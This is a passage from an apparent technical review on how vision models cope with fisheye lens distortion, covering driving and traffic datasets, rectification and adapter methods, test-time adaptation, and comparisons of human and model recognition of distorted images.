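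A training mixture can only include what the simulation produces, and warping a photograph does not add the blur, colour fringes and dark corners of a real lens. Patch Gaussian's result on chromatic aberration shows that training for one fault can make a network perform much worse on another. The overlap score could measure this effect for real equipment if researchers photographed the same labelled objects through several lenses, trained one network per lens, and tested each network on the photographs from every lens. Low scores between lenses with nearly identical distortion curves would mean that something other than geometry was limiting transfer.

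## Real fisheye cameras in cars and other systems

Tests on real fisheye images include the blur, wider scenes and unusual viewpoints that a simulated warp leaves out. Engineers use fisheye cameras because one wide lens can replace several ordinary ones. Four fisheye cameras cover the full circle around a car, while according to *Exploring Surround-View Fisheye Camera 3D Object Detection*, the driving dataset nuScenes uses six ordinary cameras and Tesla's Autopilot uses eight.

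Many cars already have fisheye cameras. US rules have required rear-view cameras since 2018 to prevent reversing accidents, and carmakers commonly fit them with fisheye lenses. Their wide views also overlap, which helps when a camera fails. The same paper simulated ordinary and fisheye cameras in identical traffic and scored 3D detectors from 0 to 1 on finding objects and placing them correctly. With every camera working, detectors scored 0.563 using six ordinary cameras and 0.485 using four fisheye cameras. Without the front and rear cameras, the score fell to 0.370 for the ordinary set but only to 0.431 for the fisheye set.

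Traffic authorities mount fisheye cameras above junctions so that one camera covers every approach. Robot builders put them on a robot's wrist, where an ordinary lens captures little besides the object being grasped. In *Rethinking Camera Choice*, Xue, Min and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to pick up a cup, fold a towel and hang a knot using only its wrist camera. In front of a richly patterned background, the arm completed 67% of the stages of these tasks with a 180° fisheye lens and 37% with a 60° ordinary lens.

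### What WoodScape contains

WoodScape, the driving dataset with four 190° cameras per car, is the usual test for models that must work on real fisheye images. Yogamani and colleagues recorded it on motorways, in cities and in car parks in the United States, Europe and China, with a laser scanner on the car to measure distances.

The dataset covers nine tasks. More than 10,000 images have outlines of individual objects in 40 categories, and about 400,000 frames have depth measurements. Other labels cover moving objects, the car's own motion and dirt on the lens, which is a common problem for cameras near the road. The dataset also includes each camera's calibration.

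The public release of WoodScape is smaller than its paper describes. *Exploiting the Distortion-Semantic Interaction in Fisheye Data* used about 8,200 images and five object categories, and made its own test set because no public one existed. Studies that use WoodScape therefore often split it differently, so their scores are hard to compare.

### Flattening the image first

Rectification lets engineers keep using a model trained on ordinary photographs, but it cannot preserve the whole view, because a perspective image cannot show points 90° or more from the optical axis. WoodScape's lenses cover 95° to each side, so they capture light from slightly behind the camera. In one of Yogamani and colleagues' examples, yellow pillars at the edge of the raw image disappear after rectification.

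The engineer has to choose a cut-off angle. The rectified image reaches 1.73f from the centre with a cut-off of 60°, 5.67f at 80° and 11.4f at 85°. Rectification also stretches the edges. If the centre keeps its scale, one pixel of an equidistant fisheye image has to fill about 7 pixels of the rectified image at 60° and about 135 at 80°, and interpolating between the original pixels leaves the edges blurred.

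A piecewise projection uses several flat images that face different directions, like the sides of a box. It can keep the full view, but straight lines break where two images meet, and an object on the seam is split between them.

A cylindrical projection wraps the image around a vertical axis. Pedestrians and lamp posts stay straight, but horizontal lines bend. For example, if a wall is 4 metres ahead and its top is 2 metres above the camera, the top edge appears 0.5f above the centre line straight ahead but 0.25f above it at 60° to the side. Yogamani and colleagues consider this projection a reasonable compromise for many driving scenes.

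All three methods need an accurate calibration while the system is running. Gangopadhyay and Wong point out that small physical changes to the camera can make the calibration inaccurate, and that the extra projection step adds delay.

The simulated traffic study measured what remains after these corrections. It ran two 3D detectors designed for ordinary cameras, BEVDet and PETR.

| Input | BEVDet | PETR |
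|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary cameras | 0.563 | 0.553 |
| Four fisheye cameras, perspective correction | 0.440 | 0.408 |
| Four fisheye cameras, cylindrical correction | 0.453 | 0.411 |

The cylindrical version did slightly better, but both corrections left a gap of 11 to 15 points. The paper attributes this gap to lost resolution, which no correction can restore. That is plausible, but the comparison also favoured the ordinary cameras, which together recorded 5.5 million pixels at each moment. The fisheye cameras recorded 2.6 million and spread them over heavily overlapping views. Some of the gap therefore comes from the choice of sensors, and sharper fisheye sensors could reduce it.

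### Adapting the filters to the lens

Berenguel-Baeta and colleagues adapted the model's filters to the lens instead of changing the image. Like Griffiths and Dansereau's RectConv, their method uses the camera's calibration to move each filter's sampling points, so that even near the image's edge the filter covers roughly what a square would cover in a perspective image.

The team compared these calibrated filters with ordinary ones on segmentation and depth estimation. They also tested ordinary filters on rectified images, which was possible only for the 165° lens. For each lens, they fine-tuned on 5,600 fisheye images. Higher segmentation scores and lower depth errors are better, with depth error measured relative to the true distance.

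| Lens and method | Segmentation, before / after fine-tuning | Depth error, before / after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 165°, ordinary filters | 15.1 / 27.7 | 0.267 / 0.251 |
| 165°, rectified images | 11.8 / 22.0 | 0.860 / 0.776 |
| 165°, calibrated filters | 13.2 / 27.9 | 0.280 / 0.251 |
| 195°, ordinary filters | 15.1 / 29.5 | 0.273 / 0.243 |
| 195°, calibrated filters | 13.7 / 30.9 | 0.292 / 0.202 |

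On perspective images, the original network scored 33.3 for segmentation and had a depth error of 0.154.

Rectification was the worst choice throughout, even after fine-tuning. This may be because it shrinks objects straight ahead to make room for the edges. If a rectified image keeps the full 165°, the central 60° of the scene takes up only 8% of its width, compared with 36% in an equidistant fisheye image.

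The results for calibrated filters support the geometric explanation less than expected. Before fine-tuning, these filters did worse than ordinary ones in every comparison, although correcting the filter shapes should have helped at once if mismatched shapes were the main problem. The interpolation errors that Griffiths and Dansereau suspected in their own converted network may be part of the reason. After fine-tuning, calibrated filters clearly reduced the depth error for the 195° lens, but they added only 1.4 points to its segmentation score, compared with 14.4 from fine-tuning alone. For the 165° lens, they made almost no difference.

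A program made these fisheye images by reprojecting panoramas of real buildings, so the study tests the geometry of a calibrated lens without its blur or colour fringes.

### One model per camera, or one for all

Fine-tuning a separate model for each camera avoids most of these geometric compromises, but someone has to label the images. For FishEye8K, a traffic dataset, two annotators spent a year drawing boxes on just over 10,000 frames, of which 8,000 remained after cleaning. A company with several kinds of camera would have to repeat some of that work for each one.

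The alternative is to train one model on images from many cameras. Gangopadhyay and Wong warn that this reduces accuracy on each camera. Their results do not test the claim directly, because they don't report how their example, UniK3D, performs on ordinary photographs. UniK3D is a depth model trained on 23 datasets from mixed cameras. On real indoor fisheye images, its typical depth error was about a third lower than that of UniDepthV2, a model built for perspective images (0.223 against 0.329). On fisheye images from cars, its error was 58% lower (2.97 against 7.09).

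The difference on the car images may have little to do with mixed training. When the researchers adapted UniDepthV2 to fisheye images with a small add-on module but left it predicting distance along the optical axis, its error stayed at 7.02. The error fell to 1.66 when the adapted model predicted straight-line distance from the camera. These two distances differ greatly near the edge of a very wide image, so a model can score badly there because it predicts a different kind of distance from the one being scored.

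Mixing noise and blur in training reduced the accuracy of Dodge and Karam's networks only slightly. Mixing lenses may also reduce accuracy only slightly, but that remains a guess until someone trains one copy of a network on images from one real camera and another copy on images from several, then tests both on each camera.

### Accuracy on real driving images

Su and colleagues tested 26 detectors from five model families on WoodScape's fisheye images. The detectors had trained on COCO's everyday photographs, with no fisheye training. Average precision ranged from 0.05 to 0.15, and the largest model in each family scored between 0.127 and 0.148. Larger models did better than very small ones, but near the top of each family's size range, further increases in size helped little.

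Full fine-tuning on 6,082 labelled images raised the best-studied of these detectors to 0.316, but some categories improved much more than others. On a stricter version of the score, which also requires accurate boxes, cars rose from 0.157 to 0.425, people from 0.157 to 0.224, and buses from 0.015 to only 0.035. The detector still misses nearly every bus after training on images from the same kind of camera, so it probably has some other problem as well, such as too few examples of buses.

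Far fewer labelled images may be enough to adapt the detector. With add-on modules and a retrained final stage, it scored 0.266 when trained on all the labelled images and averaged 0.260 when trained on 1,520 of them, about a quarter.

The team also tested whether the objects were too small to detect. They cut each image into four overlapping crops, enlarged them, and ran the detector on both the crops and the whole image. With no other change, overall precision rose only from 0.146 to 0.155. The stricter score rose from 0.163 to 0.185 for people but fell from 0.156 to 0.136 for cars. Small size explains some of the missed pedestrians but not most of the loss.

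Training used images from the front, rear and left-hand cameras, and testing used images from the right-hand one. This checks whether a model can handle a new mounting position, but the right-hand camera had the same kind of lens as the others, and both sets of images may show the same streets.

*Exploiting the Distortion-Semantic Interaction in Fisheye Data* compared objects within the same WoodScape images, which removes some of these differences. It counted an object as central if its midpoint fell in the middle half of the image's width and height. A detector trained on WoodScape scored about 0.06 higher in average precision for central objects than for those nearer the edge. Neither object size nor the number of training examples explained the gap, so the paper attributes it to distortion.

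That fits the prediction that accuracy falls towards the edge even for objects of equal pixel size. But the edge of a car camera's image is also blurrier, and some objects there are cut off by the frame. The paper's separate measure of image quality also differed clearly between the two regions, but it responds to blur as well as bending. When the researchers trained a network to group objects by region as well as category, precision improved by at most 1.1 percentage points. The 0.06 gap is within one trained model, so it doesn't include whatever the model lost, or regained through training, across the whole image.

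### Traffic cameras

The cameras in *FishEye8K* (Gochoo, Otgonbold and colleagues, 2023) are mounted on poles rather than cars. The team collected 22 short videos from 18 police cameras in Hsinchu, Taiwan, and labelled 157,000 pedestrians, bikes, cars, buses and trucks. They put all the frames from each camera into either the training set or the test set, because a fixed camera films the same background all day and a random split would have let models memorise it.

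The detector with the highest average precision, 0.663, was right about 80% of the objects it reported but found only 49% of those present. Its score was 0.72 for large objects, 0.48 for medium ones and 0.14 for small ones. It found 68% of buses and 20% of pedestrians. In one sequence, it labelled people correctly while they were close but mislabelled them as bikes as they walked away. Small objects are difficult to detect in ordinary photographs too, and the dataset has no matching ordinary images, so it can't show how much harder the lens makes them to detect.

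*A Unified Detection Pipeline for Robust Object Detection in Fisheye-Based Traffic Surveillance* (Owor, Asamoah and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry to a competition based on FishEye8K. The team sharpened blurred frames, added artificial night scenes, enlarged the images fourfold and combined four kinds of detector. They came eighth of 62 teams with an F1 score of 0.637. F1 combines the share of reported objects that are real with the share of real objects that the system finds.

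One of its detectors had seemed far better during development, when it found 94% of the cars in the validation images and 99% of its car detections were correct. These figures are not directly comparable with the competition score, which covers all five categories, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the validation images resembled the training images much more closely than the competition images did. When validation images are that similar, a model that has mostly learned a few particular junctions can appear to have solved fisheye detection.

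### What changes along with the lens

Suppose a detector scores 0.60 on ordinary street photographs and 0.30 on images from a fisheye camera above a junction. The two sets of images differ in the lens, but also in camera height, the angle at which people appear, city, traffic, light and annotation rules. The 0.30 drop alone doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

Fine-tuning does not separate the effect of distortion from the effects of other differences between datasets. A model fine-tuned on WoodScape learns how a fisheye lens distorts the shape of a car, but it also learns what streets look like from bumper height and how WoodScape's annotators drew their boxes. The improvement from fine-tuning includes all of this, so it does not measure how much the distortion alone had reduced performance.

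Collecting more field data of the same kind would not necessarily show why a model fails, because the possible causes tend to change together. Most of FishEye8K comes from a single day in July 2018, with no rain, fog or snow. Its training set has only one night-time video. If a model trained on it does badly at another junction after dark, the cause could be the darkness, the junction or the lens.

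Field tests show whether a system works where it will be used. To find out why it fails, researchers need to keep the scene the same and change only the camera.

### Swapping one real lens for another

Xue and colleagues ran nearly that experiment. They trained π0.5, a large model that controls a robot from camera images, with a 180° fisheye lens, then replaced the lens without retraining. They scored each setup by the share of task stages the robot completed over 20 trials.

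| Lens | Standard training | Training with random zoom |
|---|---|---|
| 180° (as in training) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 150° | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 220° | 0.0025 | 0.60 |

The score of 0.0025 is probably a misprint for 0.025, because 20 trials of two or three stages each cannot produce a number that small. Either way, the robot failed almost completely with the wider lens.

The researchers blame the apparent size of objects. The 150° lens makes everything in the image about 1.2 times as large, and the 220° lens about 0.8 times as large. In a separate test, they zoomed the image from a single lens in and out. The robot stopped short when objects looked bigger, as if they were closer, and reached too far when they looked smaller.

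Random zoom enlarges or shrinks each training image by a random amount, which changes the size of objects without bending them. It restored almost all of the lost performance with the 150° lens and more than half with the 220° lens. This means much of the loss came from the change in object size rather than from the bending.

Scale does not explain the whole loss. In the zoom test, π0.5 with standard training still scored 0.875 when objects looked 1.18 times as large, but only 0.50 with the real 150° lens. With random zoom in training, it scored 1.00 on images shrunk to 0.77 times their size, but only 0.60 with the real 220° lens, which shrinks objects less. The remaining loss must come from another effect of the lens, such as the shape of the distortion or the sharpness of the image, or from chance, since 20 trials leave a wide margin of error.

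The result only partly applies to image classifiers. A robot needs an object's size to judge how far to reach, but a chair's correct label doesn't depend on its size, and classifiers are normally trained on objects at many scales. The change of scale between two fisheye lenses should therefore affect a classifier less, but random zoom would also do less to help it with the bending that remains.

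## Experiments with models built or adapted for many lenses

Random zoom during training helped a robot work with lenses it had never used, without labeled images from those lenses. Researchers have also tried more general ways to make one model work with many lenses. Some give the model the shape of the lens along with the image, while others leave the model unchanged and correct its internal features. Researchers have tested the first approach on image classification in a controlled experiment. Most of the evidence for the second comes from segmentation, depth estimation and 3D reconstruction, and in the last two a lens can cause errors that don't arise in classification.

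### Cutting the image by angle

Athwale and colleagues designed their classifier, DarSwin, for calibrated cameras. It is a version of their baseline, the vision transformer Swin. It takes as input both the image and the lens curve, which relates the angle from the optical axis to distance from the image centre.

DarSwin uses the curve to place the rings of its dartboard layout so that each ring covers an equal range of θ. The tests used 16 rings and 64 wedges, which gave 1,024 patches.

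These patches contain different numbers of pixels, but the layer that turns them into tokens needs the same number of values from each. DarSwin therefore samples each patch at 100 points, ten steps outwards by ten steps around, with the outward steps also equal in θ. Most of the points fall between pixels, so their values are interpolated. The test images were only 64 pixels wide, so patches averaged four pixels each. If the rings were equally wide, the innermost patches would each cover about a fifth of a pixel.

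In the attention step, Swin adds a correction for how many rows and columns apart two patches are. DarSwin bases this correction on angles instead, with one term for the difference in θ and one for the difference in direction around the image centre. The first term is

B = a sin Δθ + b cos Δθ,

where Δθ is the difference in θ, and training sets a and b separately for each possible difference. The second term has the same form. Two patches that are 10° apart along the same wedge therefore get the same correction however far apart the lens places them in the image. All these changes add about 30,000 parameters to a network of 48 million.

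The table compares DarSwin with two alternatives. One is Swin trained and tested on images rectified using the lens formula. The other is the deformable attention transformer (DAT), which receives no information about the lens and chooses where to sample an image based on its content. In each cell, the first number is the accuracy at ξ = 0.4 and the second is the accuracy with the polynomial lens formula, as in the tests of plain Swin.

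| Training band | DarSwin | Swin on rectified images | DAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 80.3% / 82.7% | 47.5% / 85.9% | 57.5% / 65.4% |
| Low | 92.6% / 84.8% | 91.5% / 87.1% | 90.4% / 85.9% |
| Medium | 92.4% / 78.4% | 91.1% / 71.3% | 88.5% / 78.9% |
| High | 91.4% / 65.5% | 87.3% / 60.3% | 75.7% / 63.8% |

The first row matters most because its models were trained only on images in the very low distortion band, which are almost ordinary photographs. DarSwin recognised 80.3% of moderately warped images, compared with 33.9% for plain Swin. This supports the prediction that matching patches to a lens recovers lost accuracy even when the training data never included that lens.

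The comparison with rectified images is less clear. At ξ = 0.4, DarSwin led by only one to four points in three of the four bands, but by 33 points in the very low band, where the rectified version scored 47.5%. With the polynomial formula, the rectified version of the very-low-band network scored 85.9% and beat DarSwin. The normal loss of accuracy from rectification therefore can't account for the 47.5%, and Athwale and colleagues do not explain it. They state that DarSwin generalised better at every distortion level in the polynomial test, but in their own results it came first only in the high band.

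The team also removed parts of DarSwin one at a time, using a network trained on the low band. When the rings no longer followed the lens curve, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 52.2% on very low distortion and from 88.3% to 75.5% on high distortion, but by only 1.5 points on the band used for training. Other parts made much less difference. Spacing the sampling points evenly within each patch, regardless of the lens, lowered accuracy on very low distortion by one point, and basing the position correction on image radius instead of θ lowered it by about four.

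Even the complete DarSwin scored nine points lower on very low distortion than on the distortion range it was trained on, so using the exact lens curve does not remove the whole gap. The small images may contribute, since the researchers suspect that sparse sampling and interpolation limit the design.

### When nobody has calibrated the lens

Rectification and DarSwin both need a lens curve, which photographs from the web rarely come with. *GeoCalib* (Veicht, Sarlin and colleagues, 2024) estimates the curve from the picture itself. A network first estimates, at each pixel, which way "up" points in the image and the angle between the line of sight and the horizontal. It also weights each estimate by how reliable it is likely to be. Vertical edges, trees and standing people are good evidence for "up", while a bare floor provides almost none.

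An optimisation program then searches for the camera tilt, focal length and distortion that best reproduce these estimates. If the "up" directions follow a curve along a door frame, the program can fit them only by adding distortion, because a perspective camera keeps the frame straight however it is tilted.

The geometry is in the second stage, so users can change the lens formula without retraining the network. Veicht and colleagues tested this on tourist photographs from the internet. They measured how far the estimated distortion misplaced each pixel, then averaged over the image.

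| Method | Images with an average error under 1 pixel | Under 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCalib, an earlier network | 34% | 67% |
| GeoCalib, trained on undistorted images | 37% | 72% |
| GeoCalib, trained on distorted images | 40% | 76% |

The version trained only on undistorted images still did better than the earlier network, which had trained on distorted ones. But even the best version was off by more than five pixels on about a quarter of the photographs. The test also supplied the true focal length, which a user would not have. The median error in the estimated field of view was 4.4°.

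Estimating the curve of a true fisheye lens may be harder. The distortion formula in this test starts from perspective coordinates, so it can't describe a 190° car camera. But a fixed camera takes many pictures through the same lens, and Veicht and colleagues found that estimating from several images at once gave better results. Athwale and colleagues leave uncalibrated lenses to future work, so it isn't yet known how much accuracy DarSwin would lose with an estimated curve.

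### Correcting features inside a frozen model

Gangopadhyay and Wong avoid calibration with Distortion Extenders (DEX), published in August 2026. They freeze the weights of a model that works well on perspective images. A program warps a perspective photograph with randomly chosen lens coefficients to make an artificial fisheye copy. The original photograph goes through the frozen model, and the copy goes through the same model with small trainable modules inserted after each block of layers.

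The program then warps the second output back into the perspective frame so the two outputs line up pixel by pixel. Training adjusts the modules to make the outputs agree. The loss is the logarithm of one plus the size of the disagreement, averaged over the image. A disagreement of 1 gives a loss of 0.69 and a disagreement of 10 gives 2.40, so a few very bad pixels do not dominate the average. The procedure uses no labels or real fisheye photographs.

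Each module stores a short list of corrections, 12 per block for depth estimation in a transformer. If X is the table of features, with one row for each patch, and E is the table of corrections, the module replaces X with

X + AE.

Each row of A contains 12 proportions that add up to one. The module calculates them by comparing the patch's features with a learned key for each correction, much as attention compares queries with keys. For example, a patch near the rim might receive 70% of one correction and 30% of another, while a patch at the centre receives a different mixture. The modules add 6 megabytes to a 2.9-gigabyte segmentation model and about two milliseconds to the processing time for each image.

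The modules come to reflect the lens's shape without being given any information about it. Gangopadhyay and Wong trained a linear formula to predict the lens coefficients from the mixture of corrections the modules selected. Its average error was 4% for the first coefficient, which affects the picture most, and 79% for the fourth, which barely changes it.

An earlier method, Calibration Tokens, uses almost the same training procedure as DEX. In *Extending Foundational Monocular Depth Estimators to Fisheye Cameras with Calibration Tokens*, Gangopadhyay, Kim and colleagues (2025) add eight trainable tokens to the patch tokens at every layer of a transformer. The patch tokens can draw on these through attention. Each layer has its own set, which the program discards before the next layer. The method works only in transformers, whereas DEX also works in convolutional networks.

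Duan and colleagues use such tokens in Fisheye3R to adapt models that reconstruct a scene from several images. When a sequence mixes cameras, their system identifies each image as perspective or fisheye, then prevents perspective images from using the tokens. Without this step, tokens trained on fisheye sequences worsened results on perspective images. Training on both camera types protected the perspective results but weakened the fisheye correction. Blocking the tokens avoided this compromise but reduced running speed by about 6%.

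### Segmentation and detection

Segmentation results are probably a better guide to classification than depth results, because segmentation and classification both require recognising what is in an image. Gangopadhyay and Wong tested DEX on two open-vocabulary segmentation models, which take category names as text and label each pixel with the best match. On WoodScape's real fisheye images, DEX raised the overlap between predicted and true regions (on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.305 to 0.362 for LSeg, a transformer, while Calibration Tokens raised it to 0.321. For SED, a convolutional model, DEX raised it only from 0.439 to 0.449.

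The gain for LSeg depended heavily on wording. The researchers repeated the test with different names for the same ten categories.

| Examples of category names | LSeg | LSeg with DEX |
|---|---|---|
| road, human, cars | 0.305 | 0.362 |
| street, person, vehicles | 0.289 | 0.305 |
| roadway, pedestrian, automobiles | 0.227 | 0.293 |

DEX improved the score with all three sets of names, by between 0.016 and 0.066. Changing only the names shifted the unadapted model's score by up to 0.078, so choosing better names could help a user as much as correcting for the lens.

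PanopticDepth, which estimates depth and segments the scene together, improved more, from 0.160 to 0.282. Its score with categories weighted by the area they cover rose from 0.300 to 0.833, so the unadapted model had probably mislabelled large regions such as the road. LSeg's weighted score rose only from 0.819 to 0.838, so it had already labelled the large regions well.

These tests show that an adapter improves segmentation on real fisheye images without fisheye labels. None of them includes perspective images of the same streets, so they can't show what share of the accuracy lost on fisheye images the adapter recovers.

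For detection, Su and colleagues use a similar module but train it on labelled fisheye images. The last layer of each module starts at zero, so the detector initially behaves exactly as before, and training gradually adds corrections. The modules have only about 222,000 parameters, but the team also retrained the detector's final stage, which has 6.4 million. The full system uses both the whole image and the four overlapping crops from the team's test of small objects, and keeps a doubtful detection if another view supports it.

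Besides the newest detector, the system improved four older ones, raising their average precision by 0.058 to 0.083. Running five views takes about five times as much computing as running one, which is a major drawback for a robot that has to react quickly. The system needs no calibration, but it still requires labelling.

### Depth and three-dimensional reconstruction

DEX appears to help far more with depth estimation. KITTI-360 contains driving scenes from fisheye cameras with a view of about 185°. On these images, the share of pixels where UniDepthV2 predicted a distance within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance rose from 26.2% to 84.2%. Most of that rise came from changing what the model predicts.

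With DEX, UniDepthV2 predicts range (straight-line distance) instead of depth along the optical axis. At 80° from the axis, an object 10 metres away has a depth of only 1.7 metres. To score the original model against KITTI-360's measured ranges, the researchers divided each predicted depth by cos θ. If the model predicted a depth of 10 metres for that object, the conversion would give a range of 58 metres. At 90° the conversion fails because depth is zero there.

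The table shows how much the change to range contributed. The indoor images come from ScanNet++, whose fisheye lens has a narrower view of about 115°. LoRA, a general adaptation method, adds small trainable corrections to a model's weights.

| Version of UniDepthV2 | Typical error indoors | Pixels close to the truth, KITTI-360 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.329 | 26.2% |
| With DEX, still predicting depth | 0.249 | 27.1% |
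| With LoRA | 0.235 | 77.1% |
| With Calibration Tokens, predicting range | 0.223 | 76.3% |
| With DEX, predicting range | 0.200 | 84.2% |

On KITTI-360, DEX gained less than one percentage point when the model still predicted depth. The modules must learn to produce range, so their effect is not completely separate from the effect of switching to range. Still, the eight-point lead over Calibration Tokens is a better measure of what DEX's design adds than the 58-point rise over the original model. Indoors, where the view is narrower, about three-fifths of the reduction in error came without the change to range, and that part looks like a real repair of features.

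Results in the 2025 tests of Calibration Tokens also depended heavily on the scoring method. Gangopadhyay and colleagues measured relative depth, and by that standard UniDepthV2 was close to the truth on 66.3% of KITTI-360 pixels without the tokens and 66.4% with them. Another model, Depth Anything, dropped from 83.9% to 81.0% with the tokens, although its typical error improved slightly. Indoors, the tokens reduced typical errors by 12% to 17% for all three models tested.

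Fine-tuning all of UniDepthV2 on the same artificial fisheye images raised its indoor error from 0.279 to 0.432, while the tokens reduced it to 0.244. The team tried only one learning rate, but the result suggests that fine-tuning a large model on a narrow set of synthetic images can make it less accurate. This does not contradict the gains from fine-tuning on labelled images from a real camera.

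A frozen model also limits what its adapter can learn, because the adapter is trained to imitate the model's outputs and will reproduce many of its errors. Gangopadhyay and Wong adapted two versions of the convolutional depth model VNL and tested both on street scenes from KITTI-360. The version originally trained on driving scenes was close to the true depth on 60.5% of pixels, compared with only 30.1% for the version trained indoors.

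Within that limit, adaptation can compete with training on many cameras from the start. UniDepthV2 with DEX, whose modules were trained on 200,000 perspective images, scored 84.2% on KITTI-360. UniK3D, the depth model trained on a mixture of cameras, scored 81.2%. Because the two models are different, these scores don't settle which strategy is better, but a good result evidently didn't require a large collection of fisheye images.

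Duan and colleagues measured more directly what real fisheye labels add. They used three sets of training data to adapt VGGT, a model that estimates depth and camera positions from several images. The table gives the model's error in estimating how far the camera turned between images.

| Data used for adaptation | ScanNet++ | KITTI-360 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9° | 20.2° |
| Perspective images without labels | 6.1° | 12.9° |
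| Perspective images with labels | 4.9° | 10.3° |
| Labelled perspective and fisheye images | 4.4° | 2.4° |

Training on labelled fisheye images improved results substantially on KITTI-360 but only slightly on ScanNet++. The added images included other KITTI-360 scenes from the same cameras, but no fisheye images from ScanNet++. The labels therefore helped mainly with the cameras and surroundings they came from. The KITTI-360 result doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning the lens and how much from learning suburban streets, because the added scenes taught the model about both.

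To isolate the effect of the lens, Duan and colleagues rendered the same indoor scenes under seven lens settings. They trained tokens for π³, another reconstruction model, using only the Kannala–Brandt formula. The tokens reduced reconstruction error by 48% to 64% under every setting, including equidistant, stereographic and orthographic lenses. Random coefficients in that formula can produce many different curves, so the result fits the idea that the curve matters more than which formula describes it. This is the strongest evidence that one set of corrections can work for many lenses, but nobody has shown the same for classification, only for reconstruction.

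### Adjusting a classifier as images arrive

The methods so far finish training before the model processes images from the new camera. Test-time adaptation instead adjusts a trained classifier during use, based on the unlabelled images it receives.

The simplest version changes the normalisation layers found in many convolutional networks. Such a layer subtracts a mean from each feature and divides by a standard deviation, both recorded in training. The method replaces these recorded values with ones calculated from the current batch of test images. If dim lighting halves every value of a feature, the new mean and standard deviation undo the change exactly. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026), a study of small distorted photographs, uses this method as a baseline.

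If a lens warp moves a strong response from one part of a feature map to another without changing its strength, the mean and standard deviation stay the same and the normalisation layer corrects nothing. Real warps also alter the responses, but differently at the centre and the edge, while the layer applies the same correction everywhere. *Matching High-Dimensional Geometric Quantiles for Test-Time Adaptation of Transformers and Convolutional Networks* (2026) makes the general point that normalisation can't repair shifts that alter more than means and variances.

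Another method, TENT, makes the classifier more certain of its answers. It measures uncertainty as entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gives each category. With two categories, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 have an entropy of 0.69, while 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33. TENT adjusts a small set of parameters in the normalisation layers to lower the entropy of each batch.

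Lowering entropy helps if the model's first guesses are mostly right. If the model leans towards "dog" for a chair that looks bent, lowering entropy makes it more confident in "dog". A later method, EATA, tries to limit this problem by learning only from reliable images that add something new, and by reducing how much of its original training the model loses.

Classification results for these methods come mostly from standard collections of distorted photographs. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026), for example, compares TENT, EATA and several newer methods on ImageNet-C. Even the elastic warping in ImageNet-C is in random directions, so the benchmark does not test whether a method could learn a lens's fixed distortion from a stream of images.

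Reconstruction models can learn to handle unfamiliar distortion, at least when they have some information about the camera. *RayTun3R* (Sinitsyn, Araslanov and Cremers, 2026) adapts a frozen model to one fisheye camera using a short unlabelled video. A separate program finds the same points in different frames. If the model's estimates of depth and camera movement are right, they predict where each point will reappear, so the prediction error can guide training.

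The method trains only a correction to the position information attached to each patch. For the smallest model, this correction has 20 entries for distance from the image centre and 8 for direction, each with 384 numbers, totalling 10,752 parameters. Across lenses with fields of view from 110° to 200°, the correction reduced errors in estimated camera rotation by a factor of 2 to 12.

Sinitsyn and colleagues argue that the original position codes assume a perspective camera, because they change at nearly the same rate across the image. The regular grid of patches could also explain this nearly constant rate. After adaptation, the rate varied with distance from the centre, as the fisheye geometry requires. The method also straightens each patch slightly before the model processes it, so the position codes may not explain all of the improvement. The method needs a known or estimated lens formula,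 and its training signal comes from geometry. A classifier that outputs only "chair" can't use this signal because it doesn't predict where a point should reappear.

An alternative that does suit classifiers is to adjust the image instead of the model. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) searches for the version of an image that large pretrained models score as most typical. An upside-down photograph, for example, should score as most typical once it is turned upright. The method was tested on classification and segmentation models, without retraining them, under changes such as rotation and viewpoint. For an unknown fisheye lens, a similar search could undo the distortion using several values of ξ and keep the most typical result. That would remove the need for calibration, but the chosen image would still have the blurred edges and reduced view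 of any rectified picture.

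## Laboratory comparisons of people and models on distorted images

Image classifiers cope badly with new lenses unless engineers adapt them. People seem to manage without such help, so researchers often treat human vision as proof that a general tolerance of distortion is possible. The evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which people and models label the same altered pictures. People clearly did better in the early experiments, but the best models do better in some recent ones, and the outcome now depends heavily on which distortions and models the researchers chose.

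### Setting up a fair comparison

A network trained on ImageNet sorts images into 1,000 categories, more than a hundred of which are breeds of dog, while most people shown a German shepherd would just say "dog". For their 2018 experiments, Geirhos and colleagues therefore grouped ImageNet's categories into 16 everyday ones, such as airplane, chair, knife and oven. People clicked on one of the 16. For each network, the team added up the probabilities of the ImageNet categories in each group and took the group with the highest total as the network's answer.

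Adding up the probabilities in each group favours groups that contain many categories. Suppose a network gives 0.4% to each of 100 breeds of dog and 30% to the only category of chair. The total for dogs is 40%, so the answer is "dog", although no single breed was likely. *LAION-C*, a 2025 benchmark that also uses 16 groups, averages the probabilities within each group, which would make the answer "chair". Both rules are defensible, but the choice between them affects a model's score.

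Viewing time also affects the comparison, because a person can keep looking at a puzzling picture, while most classifiers process it once, from the first layer to the last. The brain also sends signals from later visual areas back to earlier ones, and standard networks have no similar feedback. Geirhos and colleagues showed each picture for 200 milliseconds, then replaced it for another 200 milliseconds with a mask, a random pattern meant to interrupt the brain's processing of the picture. The mask limits feedback as far as an experimenter can, but probably doesn't eliminate it. The experiment therefore measures what people recognize at a glance, and they might recognize much more with more time.

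Participants in the LAION-C experiment had 2.5 seconds to view each picture, more than twelve times as long, and then two seconds to click on an answer. They sat in a dark cabin with their chins on a rest 65 centimetres from the screen. Each picture took up about 5.7 centimetres on the screen, or 5° of their view, so it fell on the central part of the retina, where vision is sharpest.

Practice can also bias the comparison. The LAION-C warm-up included distorted pictures, but with different distortions from the main test, so that nobody would have practised on the test distortions beforehand. During the test, people saw five blocks of 60 pictures with the same type of distortion and could have got used to it, while the models' weights stayed fixed.

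### Measuring whether two observers fail on the same images

Two observers can both label 80% of the images correctly and still fail on completely different ones. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) proposed a measure of this called error consistency. It starts with the share of images on which the observers agree, meaning that both are right or both are wrong, and corrects it for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

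κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

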